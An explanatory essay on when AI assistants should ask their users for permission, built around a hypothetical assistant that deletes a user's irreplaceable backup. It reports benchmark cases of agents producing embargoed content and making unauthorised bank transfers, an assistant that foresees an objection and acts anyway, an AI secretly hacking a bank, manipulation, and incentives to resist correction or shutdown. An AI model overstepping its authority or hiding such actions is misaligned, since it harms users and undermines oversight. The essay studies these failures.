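Users may have less say in these predictions than they would like. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. It concludes that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails.

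### Foreseeing an objection and acting anyway

Suppose Dana's assistant opens the backup and writes in its notes, "These recordings seem to be of the user's late father, and she would probably want to keep them." It then deletes the backup because it is the largest file on the disk. The assistant predicted correctly what Dana would want but didn't act on it. In Christiano's terms, this would be a failure of intent alignment rather than a mistake of knowledge.

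*AgentAbstain* found similar behaviour. In some of its tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning sign from one of its tools and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. In a simulated bank, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable but still made unauthorised transfers of $500.

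The 74% doesn't show that agents foresaw an objection in all those cases, because a warning can be in the text a model has processed without affecting its prediction of what the user wants. The acknowledgments are better evidence, since the model had at least identified the relevant fact. Even then, it might have predicted that the user would prefer the transfer to a delay. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could describe the same action to the same model, ask whether the user would want to be consulted, and compare its answer with what it did during the task. If it answers yes but acted without asking, a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

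Agents ask at different rates in different harnesses, which suggests that something besides prediction affects how often they ask. Huang and colleagues tested the same five models in four harnesses. When information was missing or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. The models had the same general knowledge of what people mind in every harness, but a harness also controls which information a model sees, and that could account for some of the difference.

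Making models more capable may not solve this. In *AgentAbstain*, models that could complete a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the paired version, where they should have stopped. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

If an assistant doesn't act on its predictions, a more accurate value model won't help Dana. Its designers could train it to act on them, or give a separate system the power to stop it. Claude Code's classifier is one such system. It checks each action before it runs and has no task of its own to finish, so it has less reason to allow deleting the backup to free eleven gigabytes. But it still has to recognise that Dana would object.

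## Mistakes the principal never hears about

When Dana's assistant asks whether it may delete an old browser cache, she says yes, and the assistant learns that it doesn't need to ask about such files. If she says no, it learns to be more careful with them. But if it deletes the phone backup without asking, she says nothing, because she doesn't know it happened. The assistant gets the same silence when it correctly deletes a cache without asking.

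Dana's answers therefore correct the assistant's model of her values only in the cases it asks about. An assistant that learns from her reactions will also tend to ask less over time, whether or not it should, because she complains about needless questions but can't complain about questions it failed to ask.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gives a mathematical model of learning from this kind of feedback. A learner sees a series of apples, some of them rotten, and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. For Dana's assistant, tasting an apple corresponds to asking about a file, so tasting a rotten apple is a needless question and discarding a good one is a missed question.

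Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result of that work. Suppose a learner that always heard the right answer afterwards would ask at most *M*₊ needless questions and miss at most *M*₋. A learner that hears the answer only when it asks can then keep its average number of mistakes over *T* files down to

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

We can get the second term by having the assistant ask about a random share *p* of the files it would otherwise delete silently. This adds at most *pT* needless questions. Each error in its value model causes an average of 1/*p* missed questions before a random question exposes it, so *M*₋ errors cause an average of *M*₋/*p*. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

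Suppose *T* is 6,000, *M*₊ is 20 and *M*₋ is 5. An assistant that always received the right answer would make at most 25 mistakes. If it receives the answer only when it asks, the limit rises to about 366, and it has to ask about 2.9% of the files it classifies as safe.

Raman and colleagues also show that the number of mistakes depends heavily on which kind of mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose Dana wants a say about every kind of file except one. If the assistant asks every time, its first needless question reveals the exception, so it makes only one mistake. Now suppose she wants a say about only one kind, and the assistant doesn't know which. If it always heard the right answer, it would again make only one mistake. But if it gets feedback only when it asks, and there is no limit on the number of kinds, its mistakes grow in proportion to √*T*. Dana's disk is much closer to the second case,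 because she cares about very few of her files.

With only a hundred kinds of file, the assistant could ask about each kind once. But it would have to know which files belong to the same kind, and it might group her father's messages with the podcasts.

Later work has changed the model's rules without removing the difficulty. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a method that doesn't rely on random questions and makes only slightly more mistakes than one that does. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses the order of the cases. Dana's assistant could likewise start with the files where it would learn most from the answers, but it would still get no feedback on the files it doesn't ask about.

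### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a related problem in bail decisions. A "label" is the outcome that a program learns to predict, in this case whether a defendant returns for trial. When a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned. Judges choose whom to release, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. If judges jail teenagers who are in gangs and release the rest, but the records don't mention gangs, a program trained on those records will underestimate how risky the jailed teenagers are.

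Dana's assistant creates its own records in this way. Suppose that after a month they show that she approved 98% of the deletions it asked about. That rate is weak evidence about the deletions it made without asking, because the assistant chose which ones to ask about. The unasked deletions are safer than the others if it chooses well, but they include the worst ones if it chooses badly, and the records might look the same in both cases.

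A common correction for biased samples gives more weight to underrepresented cases. If the assistant asks about letters half as often as photographs, each answer about a letter can count twice. But if it never asks about audio files, it has no answers about them to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on this problem, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

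Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Some judges release far more people than others, so the most lenient judge's outcomes cover many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The researchers can let a program choose which of the lenient judge's released defendants to jail, until it releases as few people as the stricter judge does. They then compare how many of the people released by the program and by the stricter judge failed to return to court.

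The maker of Dana's assistant could do something similar by giving a random group of customers a version that asks about many more files. Their answers would show how often the usual version misses a question, but not whether it is about to miss one with Dana. The maker would have to run this experiment deliberately, because ordinary use produces the wrong data. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

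### How one lucky answer can stop the questions

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an assistant can do if it ignores this. In the experiments, a language model answers each question 20 times, and the system counts how many answers agree. The system then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert, who is always right. It learns whether the model was right only if it consults the expert.

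The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, so if experts reply immediately, the system should consult them whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. A simple method estimates the accuracy at each level of agreement from the reviews so far. Suppose the true accuracy at some level is 60%. If the first answer an expert reviews at that level is right, the estimate is 100%. The system then stops consulting experts at that level, so it gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

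Saketos and colleagues ran the simple method 100 times on the same set of mathematics questions, with 100,000 questions in each run. They compared its total cost with that of a policy that knew the true accuracies. The extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs and was highest when the system consulted experts least.

The paper's own method uses a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews. With 100,000 questions, the model has to be right 49 times in a row at a given level of agreement before this estimate reaches 75%. On a set of medical questions, the pessimistic method had an average extra cost of 100, against 2,237 for the simple method. A system that trusted agreement alone would have done badly on those questions, because the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

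Pessimism is a good remedy when a mistake is only a few times as bad as a question. It is much less practical for Dana's backup. If a mistake there would be 500 times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask whenever there is more than a 0.2% chance that she minds. By the same formula, it would need about 5,400 approvals in a row for a single kind of file to rule out a chance that high, and her disk job has only 6,000 steps.

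Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, need far fewer questions because they make a stronger assumption. They imagine a hospital that can either pay to test a patient or predict from the symptoms whether the patient is sick. It tests the borderline patients and relies on its predictions for the rest. They prove that, with high probability, the hospital can always keep its share of wrong predictions below a chosen limit. It needs more tests than a hospital that knew the risks from the start, but the difference grows only with √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

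This works on the assumption that one smooth curve links symptoms to risk for everyone, so the hospital can learn about patients it doesn't test by testing borderline ones. If Dana's assistant fitted such a curve to file size and age, her answers about borderline files would make it more confident that a large, old backup is safe to delete. The guarantee also limits only the number of mistakes, regardless of how serious each one is.

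### Reporting silent actions at random

The assistant could instead show Dana a random sample of the things it did without asking. It can draw the sample without guessing what she cares about. Because every silent action is equally likely to be included, her reactions also represent how she would react to the rest, which solves the problem of selective labels.

Suppose the assistant now takes 10,000 silent actions a day for Dana, one of which it should have asked her about. If it reports 1% of them, she reads 100 reports a day. Each missed question has a 1% chance of being reported, so she sees one about every 100 days, after about 100 have occurred. The table assumes that each report takes her ten seconds to read.

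| Share reported | Reports a day | Reading time a day | Average days until she meets a missed question | Missed questions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 500 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 10 | 10 |

These are averages, and with 1% reported there is a 37% chance that she still hasn't seen a mistake after 100 days. She also has to notice it among about 10,000 reports that don't matter. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers noticed only 5% of dangerous commands. If she noticed mistakes at that rate, her average wait would be 2,000 days.

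Random reporting works much better for frequent mistakes. Suppose the assistant has begun shortening the captions on Dana's photographs, 200 times a day. If 1% of these changes are reported, there is an 87% chance that at least one appears in the first day's reports. She can tell the assistant to stop and restore all the captions from a copy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) warns that an agent that doesn't escalate when it is wrong will spread errors at scale, but such errors are the easiest to find by sampling.

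The phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues is a real example of asking after the fact. Its sample wasn't strictly random, but one question a day was enough to show that apps regularly did things the phone owners didn't want.

A clean record is less informative. If Dana reads 3,000 random reports in a month and objects to none, the true rate of missed questions could still be one in a thousand, or ten a day.

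Random reporting is nearly useless for something that happens only once. In the original job, the assistant would report 60 of its 6,000 steps, with a 1% chance of including the deletion of the phone backup. Even if the report included it, Dana would read it after the backup was gone. If the assistant instead asked about a random 1% of files before deleting them, it would save the backup 1% of the time. To save it 95% of the time, it would have to ask about 95% of the files.

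Keeping deleted files for a month helps with some mistakes that would otherwise be irreversible. If the assistant deletes one precious recording a day and Dana finds out on day 100, she can recover the last 30, but the first 70 are gone.

Choosing the sample size also involves a value judgment. The share from the apple-tasting calculation, √(*M*₋/*T*), is best when a missed question is as bad as a needless one. If a missed question is *L*/*c* times as bad, the best share becomes √(*L* × *M*₋ / (*c* × *T*)). With the earlier figures, this is 13% when a missed question is 20 times as bad and 65% when it is 500 times as bad. The assistant's maker could choose one ratio for all customers, so this supports the middle reading but not the strong one.

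Even if the assistant chooses at random to report on the backup, it has to mention the voice messages, or Dana will ignore the report. If she objects, the assistant has to work out whether she minds losing backups, audio files or anything to do with her father. Plaut and colleagues' help-seeking agents also ask at random now and then, but they can apply an answer to other cases only because they have a measure of how similar the cases are.

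### Reporting suspicious actions more often

Dana would find more mistakes if the assistant reported suspicious actions more often. Suppose it marks 100 of its 10,000 daily actions as suspicious and draws half of its 100 daily reports from them. If the missed question is among the marked actions, she will see such a case every two days on average. If it is among the other 9,900, she will wait an average of 198 days, about twice as long as before.

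To mark an action as suspicious, the assistant has to predict that Dana might mind it, which takes a value model. This will often be the same model the assistant relied on when it decided not to ask, but it can still be useful. Suppose the assistant asks whenever it puts the chance of an objection above 0.2%. If it put the chance for the backup at 0.1%, the backup will be near the top of the suspicious list, but if it put the chance at one in a million, the backup will be near the bottom. Oversampling suspicious actions therefore corrects slight errors in the value model faster and large ones more slowly. A second model, trained differently, might catch some of the large errors.

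In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied a case where random checks look particularly wasteful. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. The program gets feedback only on posts that a human reviews. Lykouris and Weng show that it isn't enough to choose posts for review by the immediate benefit, because a review also improves later decisions about similar posts. They also object to reserving a fixed part of the reviewers' time for labelling, since posts arrive unevenly.

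Their program therefore looks for kinds of post on which it could still be making serious mistakes because it has seen too few reviews, and sends these to the front of the queue one at a time. This is better than looking for posts that the program already rates as harmful, because a kind of post that nobody has reviewed will stand out. But somebody has to divide the posts into kinds and decide how to measure harm. On Dana's disk, a recording of her father wouldn't stand out if the assistant filed it under "old audio" and she had already approved hundreds of deletions there.

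A sensible compromise is to use most of the reports for suspicious actions and the rest for a random sample of everything else. As long as every action has some known chance of being selected, the maker can estimate the total number of mistakes by giving more weight to reports on actions that were less likely to be selected.

### Visible results, logs and complaints

Dana can also notice a silent action without being told about it. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) distinguishes systems that get feedback only when they leave a decision to someone else from those that get it only when they decide for themselves. An assistant whose actions have visible results can get feedback in both cases. If it rearranges the icons on Dana's desktop, she will notice and tell it to put them back.

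Visible results work when the principal soon looks at what has changed, but people are much better at noticing something unwanted than something missing. Raman and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The user sees any advertisement it lets through and can mark it as spam, but often never checks whether it has hidden a letter from an old friend. If the filter learns only from what users see, they will correct it for being too lenient but not for being too strict. Dana may not look for her father's messages until the anniversary of his death, and may then assume she lost them herself.

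A log records every action, but Dana can no more read ten thousand lines a day than answer ten thousand questions. The log becomes useful once she has a reason to look. If a random report shows that the assistant has deleted one family recording, she can search the log for other deletions from the same folder and may find a hundred mistakes. The search works only if the log describes the files in words she would think of, and she can recover the files only if the assistant has kept copies.

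Other people will tell Dana about some actions that affect them. If the assistant cancels her dental appointment, the dentist may ring to ask why, and if it sends her sister a curt email, her sister will complain. Dana learns of a mistake this way only if the other person notices it, knows whom to tell and has a reason to complain. Other people won't see mistakes in her private files, and those who benefit from a mistake have little reason to report it. If the assistant accepts a plumber's inflated quote without asking Dana, the plumber won't tell her it was too high.

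## How much of the principal's values the assistant must know

Because Dana hears about so few of her assistant's mistakes, the assistant has to start with some idea of what she would mind. The less it needs to know at the start, the more work consultation saves its designers. If a rough model of her values is enough to tell it when to ask, her answers can supply the rest, but if it needs a nearly complete model, the designers have already done the work they hoped to avoid.

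### A cup of tea

Armstrong took the second view in 2021. Everything an AI does affects the world in many ways, so each decision trades some effects against others. He accepted that a very powerful AI could make someone a cup of tea without destroying the world. But he thought that to work out which trade-offs were acceptable on the way, it would have to know so much about human preferences that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway".

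Shah thought an AI needed only as much knowledge of values as a well-motivated human assistant has. When people described disasters caused by gaps in an AI's knowledge of values, he usually thought that the situation was unlikely, that the AI could ask, or that the outcome didn't matter much. In one of his examples, an AI doesn't know whether a person would rather explore space or stay on Earth, guesses that they want to stay, and takes irreversible steps that keep them there. The AI could avoid this mistake without knowing which the person preferred, as long as it knew that people want to make such choices themselves.

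Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compared two instructions that Alice might give her personal assistant. In the first, she asks it to help her as much as possible while being very sure to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and adds that it can always do nothing when in doubt. In the second, she asks it to distil her preferences into a utility function and then maximize it.

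Byrnes thought the first job was basically doable. The assistant would watch Alice, ask her many questions early on, and sometimes fail to help because every option looked risky. It would act only when several kinds of evidence agreed, for example that Alice had done similar things herself, had seemed happy when other people did them, and had said it was fine. The second job is much harder, because the assistant's preferences would have to match Alice's in every situation, however bizarre. It is also more dangerous, because if Alice described one of her wishes wrongly, the assistant would pursue the wrong version as hard as it could.

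Dana's disk gives a rough idea of how much less an assistant must know to decide what to ask about than to know her values in full. Suppose she would mind losing 20 of the 6,000 files. Picking out those 20 takes about 190 bits of information, as much as the answers to 190 yes-or-no questions when each answer is equally likely. Ranking all 6,000 files from most to least precious takes about 67,000 bits, so an assistant that knows only which files to ask about has less than 0.3% of the information in the ranking. A utility function would contain still more information, because it would also specify how much more Dana values one file than the next.

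Armstrong could reply that 190 bits is only the length of the answer, and that finding it takes far more knowledge. To see that an old voice message belongs among the 20, the assistant may have to understand families, grief and why people keep recordings, and the same understanding would help it rank the other files. This is a fair point, but that understanding isn't enough to rank all of them. Dana's sister has it and still couldn't say, without asking, whether Dana would rather lose her captions or her university essays.

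Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI might find it easier to recognise harmless effects than improvements. Armstrong answered that many harmless actions combine good and bad effects, so the AI must weigh them against each other. Clearing a browser's stored data, for instance, frees up space but logs Dana out of several websites. The assistant needs precise weights only when the good and bad effects nearly balance. Even then, a mistake matters little if both effects are small, and the assistant can ask if they are large. In the earlier backup calculation, it only had to know whether Dana's loss would be more than 50 times the trouble of a question.

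### Learning what people generally accept

Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was imagining a long list of things Alice cares about, such as keeping all her teeth, watching football and having a nice view from her window. If designers had to teach an AI each item separately, a list long enough to keep Alice safe would be almost as long as a complete one, so they might as well finish it.

Byrnes separated the AI's task of learning what people accept from its designers' task of making it act on what it has learned. He thought an AI could form a decent concept of behaviour that people widely regard as uncontroversial by watching a lot of YouTube videos. If the norms were more complicated, the AI would need more videos, but the designers' task would be no harder. Similarly, an employer can tell a new employee to follow the dress code in the same few words whether the code is one page long or fifty.

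Language models have since made the first part of this claim look strong. The second part is more doubtful, because following the norms and only appearing to follow them look the same in nearly every video. Armstrong developed this objection in a follow-up, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* (2021). For example, an AI might persuade someone to do something reasonable with an ordinary explanatory video whose colour scheme happens to hypnotise that particular viewer, and an observer would see nothing unusual.

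Byrnes replied that the AI would compare its whole plan, as it understood it, with its own concept of following norms, rather than have people grade how its behaviour looked from outside. A plan that included hypnosis wouldn't match. That deals with the video if the AI has the right concept. But another commenter had warned that a system searching for plans that satisfy handwritten criteria will tend to find ones that violate something nobody wrote down. A learned concept with gaps could fail in the same way, and more complicated norms leave more room for gaps. So the designers' part may get harder after all, at least for an AI that searches very widely for plans.

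Dana's problem is that deleting old backups is a normal way to free up space. But people also have norms about asking. Someone helping a friend clear out a late parent's house would ask before throwing away a shoebox of letters. An assistant that had learned this norm and listened to the voice messages would ask about them, even if it knew little else about Dana. Byrnes thought capturing one person's idiosyncrasies and edge cases would take much more work, so the assistant might still delete a file that looks worthless to everyone but Dana.

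### When doing nothing does harm

Alice says that doing nothing is always OK with her. This is a fact about her values, and the first instruction would be much harder to follow without it.

In a fuller version of his proposal, Byrnes wanted the AI to check each plan against several descriptions, such as "the supervisor wouldn't like this". If the plan matched any of them by more than about 1%, the AI would leave things alone. Dana's assistant puts the chance that she minds losing the backup at 2%, so under this rule it would keep the file and wait for her. With the earlier figures of 10 for the free space and 500 for the possible loss, keeping the file is the right choice even if she can't answer.

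Suppose, though, that Dana is on a train with no signal. Her laptop at home is about to run out of room for a video her sister is sending, which her sister will then delete. The space is now worth 40, so deleting the backup silently is worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 500 = 29.2, but under the rule the assistant still keeps the backup. If the assistant can't safely delete anything else, keeping the backup is better only if the space is worth less than about 10.2. To judge whether it is, the assistant needs to know how much Dana wants the video, which is as much a fact about her values as how much she would miss the voice messages.

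Stopping halfway can also do harm. If the assistant moves half of Dana's photographs to a new folder and then stops because it has doubts, her photo program may no longer match the pictures with their captions, which would leave her worse off than if the assistant had never started.

Byrnes left it to people to keep such an AI out of jobs like driving a car or running an electric grid, where it would have to decide quickly and inaction is dangerous. Designers can judge once which jobs to rule out, as the middle reading allows.

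He also saw that an AI with this default might never do anything, so he wanted it to have a motive to ask. To stop it from wording its questions to get the answers it wanted, he suggested that it might instead send its supervisor a large quantity of internal data. The supervisor would examine the data with special tools and adjust the AI's motives. An engineer might manage this, but Dana would again have to rely on a summary.

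### What the law expects of a human agent

Shah's well-motivated human assistant has a legal counterpart in the agent, a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that American courts apply to agents. Dana's software doesn't qualify, because an agent must be a person, but the rules show how much lawyers expect a human in its place to know about the principal.

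Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts when the agent knows, or has reason to know, that the principal would wish to have them, or when they are material to the agent's work. So an agent can't satisfy the rule without some idea of what the principal would wish to know.

Other sections have similar requirements. An agent has actual authority to do something only while the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it. That authority ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If Dana bought a second disk halfway through the job, a human agent ought to wonder whether she still wanted her old backups deleted. An agent who wants permission for something otherwise disloyal, such as selling the principal the agent's own house, must disclose every material fact that "would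 reasonably affect the principal's judgment". The agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated she already knows or doesn't wish to know.

These rules depend on the wishes of a particular principal, which supports the strong reading, but they require only a reasonable understanding of those wishes. Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces, an agent who knows what the principal means by certain words should use that meaning. Otherwise the agent should interpret the words as a reasonable person in that position would, given the context. The agent therefore needs a general model of people plus whatever it has noticed about this principal. Deleting the backup would break these rules if the agent had just listened to the messages, but probably not if the agent had never heard of Dana's father.

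The law can accept reasonable mistakes partly because courts can award compensation for unreasonable ones and society survives both kinds. Armstrong was thinking about AI systems so powerful that one mistake might leave no chance to recover, so he had reason to set a stricter standard. His argument is much weaker when applied to what an assistant on a laptop must know.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who decide what is best for someone else. The agent must interpret instructions as the principal would wish at the time. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, also distinguishes two kinds of consent. For ordinary business, the principal's original grant of authority is enough, so the agent needn't ask about each transaction. For a disloyal act, the principal must consent to that act or to a specific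 type of act. This second rule applies to all principals because most of them expect loyalty. The maker of Dana's assistant could combine the two methods by listing actions that always need permission and requiring the assistant to understand Dana reasonably well in everything else.

A human agent has the advantage of being human, but one reader of Armstrong's follow-up argued that this isn't essential. Alice could help Bob without knowing everything he would want on reflection, the reader said, and she could probably help an alien too, though she would make some mistakes. Armstrong doubted it, because she would read human assumptions into everything the alien said. The reader answered that she should first learn how the alien thinks, and be very conservative until then. But being conservative works only if she can tell which actions are harmless. The reader conceded that she might fail with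 an alien for whom the worst possible event was someone saying a certain word. An AI system that has learned from human writing is in a better position with people than Alice is with the alien, since it starts with plenty of evidence about what people find harmless.

### Asking when to ask

The assistant could try to make up for what it doesn't know by asking Dana when she wants it to ask. Shah proposed something like this for hard cases. Armstrong had described one in which an AI's actions will determine which of two new AI designs people use, with unpredictable consequences either way. Shah thought the AI should explain the options and ask. If the answer depended on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that didn't settle the matter, it could choose at random or take an average. If there was no time for this, it should go with its best guess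 about what the person would prefer.

Armstrong objected that even the first step is difficult. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters if there is a cat between the machine and the wall. Asking in advance doesn't solve this. If the machine asked its owner whether to check before every six-centimetre move, the owner would say no without thinking of the cat. The machine could then ask about exceptions, but there are countless exceptions, and choosing which ones to mention is the same kind of problem as choosing which moves to ask about.

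This regress can end, because one question about when to ask can cover many actions. Suppose the assistant sorts Dana's 6,000 files into 300 groups of 20, then sorts the groups into 15 types. It can ask about all 15 types in one message, but only after deciding which files are alike. If it puts 1% of the files in the wrong group and 1% of the groups in the wrong type, about 119 files end up under the wrong type, and Dana's answers won't properly apply to them.

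The assistant can also stop at any level and fall back on a default.

| Default | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | Inaction does little harm |
| Follow the best guess | The guess is good, or a mistake matters little |
| Choose at random | The options are about equally good for the principal |
| Take an average | The principal would accept a compromise |
| Ask anyway | The principal has time to read the question properly |

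Each default depends on an assumption about the principal's values, though usually a modest one that a designer could make for most people. Averaging makes the least sense on a laptop, since keeping half of a voice message is no compromise between keeping it and deleting it. Dana could also choose the default herself by telling the assistant to keep anything it has doubts about. This short instruction ends the regress with her own judgment, but it wouldn't apply if the assistant were wrongly certain about the backup.

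Armstrong considered a rule that the AI should go up a level, asking the person how to ask a question, once it could get them to give any answer it liked. But a very persuasive AI might have that ability from the start, so it would ask how to ask about every six-centimetre move.

His earlier *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) also discusses how questions shape answers. *Corrigibility* here means, roughly, being helpful to people and keeping them in control. In its example, an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top. A fair valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire was looking for.

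The billionaire may say that he cares only whether his grandnephews are kind, while the valet knows that he also enjoys flattery. Or he may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. In either case, the valet can't present the choice fairly without deciding which of the billionaire's wishes count. Armstrong concluded that keeping someone in control over the long term requires working out nearly all of their values, and that corrigibility adds little once that is done. He thought weaker versions of corrigibility could still help while people were building better systems.

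One commenter suggested that the valet describe the arguments he expects to sway the billionaire and ask which ones the billionaire would approve of hearing. This is another question about how to ask, and it works if there are only a few arguments. Armstrong's reasoning is most convincing when people's wishes are unsettled. But Dana's wish to keep her father's messages is settled, so any question that mentions them will probably get the right answer, however the assistant phrases it.

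### A rough model and a wish to improve it

The best-known argument that a rough model can be enough is Christiano's in *Corrigibility* (2017). He thought an AI wouldn't need a very accurate model of people's preferences to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Similarly, an AI that knows someone's preferences only approximately can still predict that the person would like it to learn those preferences better. If the AI acts on that prediction, it will help people find and correct its mistakes.

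Christiano compared this with an AI that pursues a person's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If its idea of those values is slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction, and the two become adversaries. He therefore wanted the AI to act on people's short-term preferences, including their preference for being able to correct it. He described the result as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designers could start from many imperfect models and still reach an acceptable outcome.

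Dana's assistant could apply this through habits that require very little knowledge of her. It would keep deleted files for a month, tell her what it was least sure about, and ask her now and then whether anything important was missing. Any of these habits might save the voice messages.

But Dana can correct only the mistakes she can see. Suppose the assistant has 100 false beliefs about what she minds, and half of them lead to visible mistakes. Each month she corrects 30% of that half, while changes in her circumstances add three new false beliefs of each kind. After a year, the beliefs that lead to visible mistakes have fallen from 50 to about ten, while those that lead to hidden mistakes have risen from 50 to 86. A sincere wish to improve helps with hidden mistakes only if the assistant also finds ways to make them visible, such as telling Dana about a random selection of the actions it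 would otherwise not report.

Christiano acknowledged that his argument applied mostly to situations like those the AI was trained in, and that an AI that learns to accept correction might not do so reliably elsewhere. He expected more capable systems to make better predictions about people. Proponents of making openness to correction an AI's only goal have since disputed his claim that this openness would emerge by itself in a system trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

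Wei Dai raised a different doubt in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). As best he could describe it, when he tries to be corrigible he builds a model of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what their request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request, the person's values and, above all, their control over the outcome. If he is right, deferring to someone well already requires a fairly rich model of their values. He added that people can't access much of this knowledge through introspection, so they couldn't write it down for a machine.

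Dai was responding to Christiano's plan to train AI by breaking tasks into small pieces that a person could safely supervise. He compared it to showing a skilled translator only a few words at a time. The translator can't use everything they know about the language, and may not notice that a sentence is ambiguous. An AI trained on small pieces of a task might similarly take requests too literally. This part of his objection applies less to language models that learn from whole documents and conversations, but his description of what deference involves doesn't depend on the training method.

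Their discussion centered on an example in which someone asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that this is against the person's morals. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had kept the theft secret *because* it expected the person to object. He thought a competent AI would avoid the mistake, and that one such mistake wouldn't be severe enough to stop people from correcting the AI afterwards. On this view, a rough model of the person's values can get many things wrong, as long as people can still find out and the losses aren't too great. Neither condition is met if the assistant deletes the only copy of Dana's messages without telling her.

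### Following instructions and taking the initiative

Later work has tried to make AI systems willing to accept correction without relying on what they believe about people. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that a system that has partly learned a goal often has a reason to avoid further changes to it, since a system is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps pursuing them. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. According to the 2026 version of the paper, designers can make nearly any goal corrigible without making the system perform worse. The method uses the reward the system predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up.

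If this works, Dana's assistant will accept her corrections even if its model of her is poor. But a goal that gives it no reason to resist corrections may not motivate it to seek them. The method therefore makes it safer to start with a rough value model, though the assistant still needs another way to work out what to ask.

Herd's instruction-following assistant may need a smaller value model than a value-aligned one, depending on how much initiative it takes. Participants in one forum discussion imagined asking an AI to fetch some coffee. An AI that took as much initiative as possible might rearrange the person's life until they slept better and no longer wanted coffee. One that took very little would just fetch the coffee, and would need to know much less about the person. Most people want something in between, and they also have preferences about how far the AI should go.

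The same discussion included the example of someone who keeps trying to give up smoking and failing. Their behaviour could mean that they don't really want to smoke and each cigarette is a mistake, or that they do want to smoke and the attempts to stop are the mistake. Suppose this person tells an assistant to order cigarettes. On the first interpretation, the assistant should probably check with them, but on the second, the question would only annoy them. An assistant that follows the instruction literally doesn't have to choose between the interpretations, but it never asks.

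### When the principal would not object

An AI can predict a person's reactions correctly and still do something wrong. Shah gave a crude example in which an AI injects someone with heroin because it predicts that they will then want more. The prediction is right, but the AI should have consulted the wishes the person had before the injection. Similarly, if Dana's assistant spent a year persuading her that old recordings were clutter, she would approve deleting the backup, and an assistant that predicted her answer perfectly would find no objection.

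Dai's examples from the 2021 discussion are harder, because the person's present wishes don't settle them either. In one, someone about to make a decision receives a new moral argument relevant to it from a friend. Their AI suspects that a hostile AI has taken control of the friend and is using the argument to manipulate them. Shah thought the AI should explain its worry, make sure the person understood the risks and let them decide. Dai replied that people who read such messages would be open to manipulation, while those who refused would cut themselves off from discussing philosophy with anyone else. Shah hoped the AI could warn that an argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments, but Dai pointed out that the counterarguments could be manipulative too.

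In another example, someone asks their AI to make them more faithful to a religion or cause. They asked for the help, so they won't object to it now, and if it works, they won't object later. Shah thought this seemed fine, perhaps with a warning, so long as most people didn't fix their values permanently. Dai thought many might, because loyalty to a cause earns status within a group and others would feel pressure to keep up.

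Shah distinguished these cases from the ones he had been defending against Armstrong. In the space example, the AI doesn't know what the person wants and can find out by asking, whereas in most of Dai's cases it knows and things go wrong anyway. Shah and Dai disagreed widely about how much such cases matter. Shah guessed, in what he called very fake numbers, that failures of intent alignment were 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to threaten humanity's future, while Dai put the ratio between one and five.

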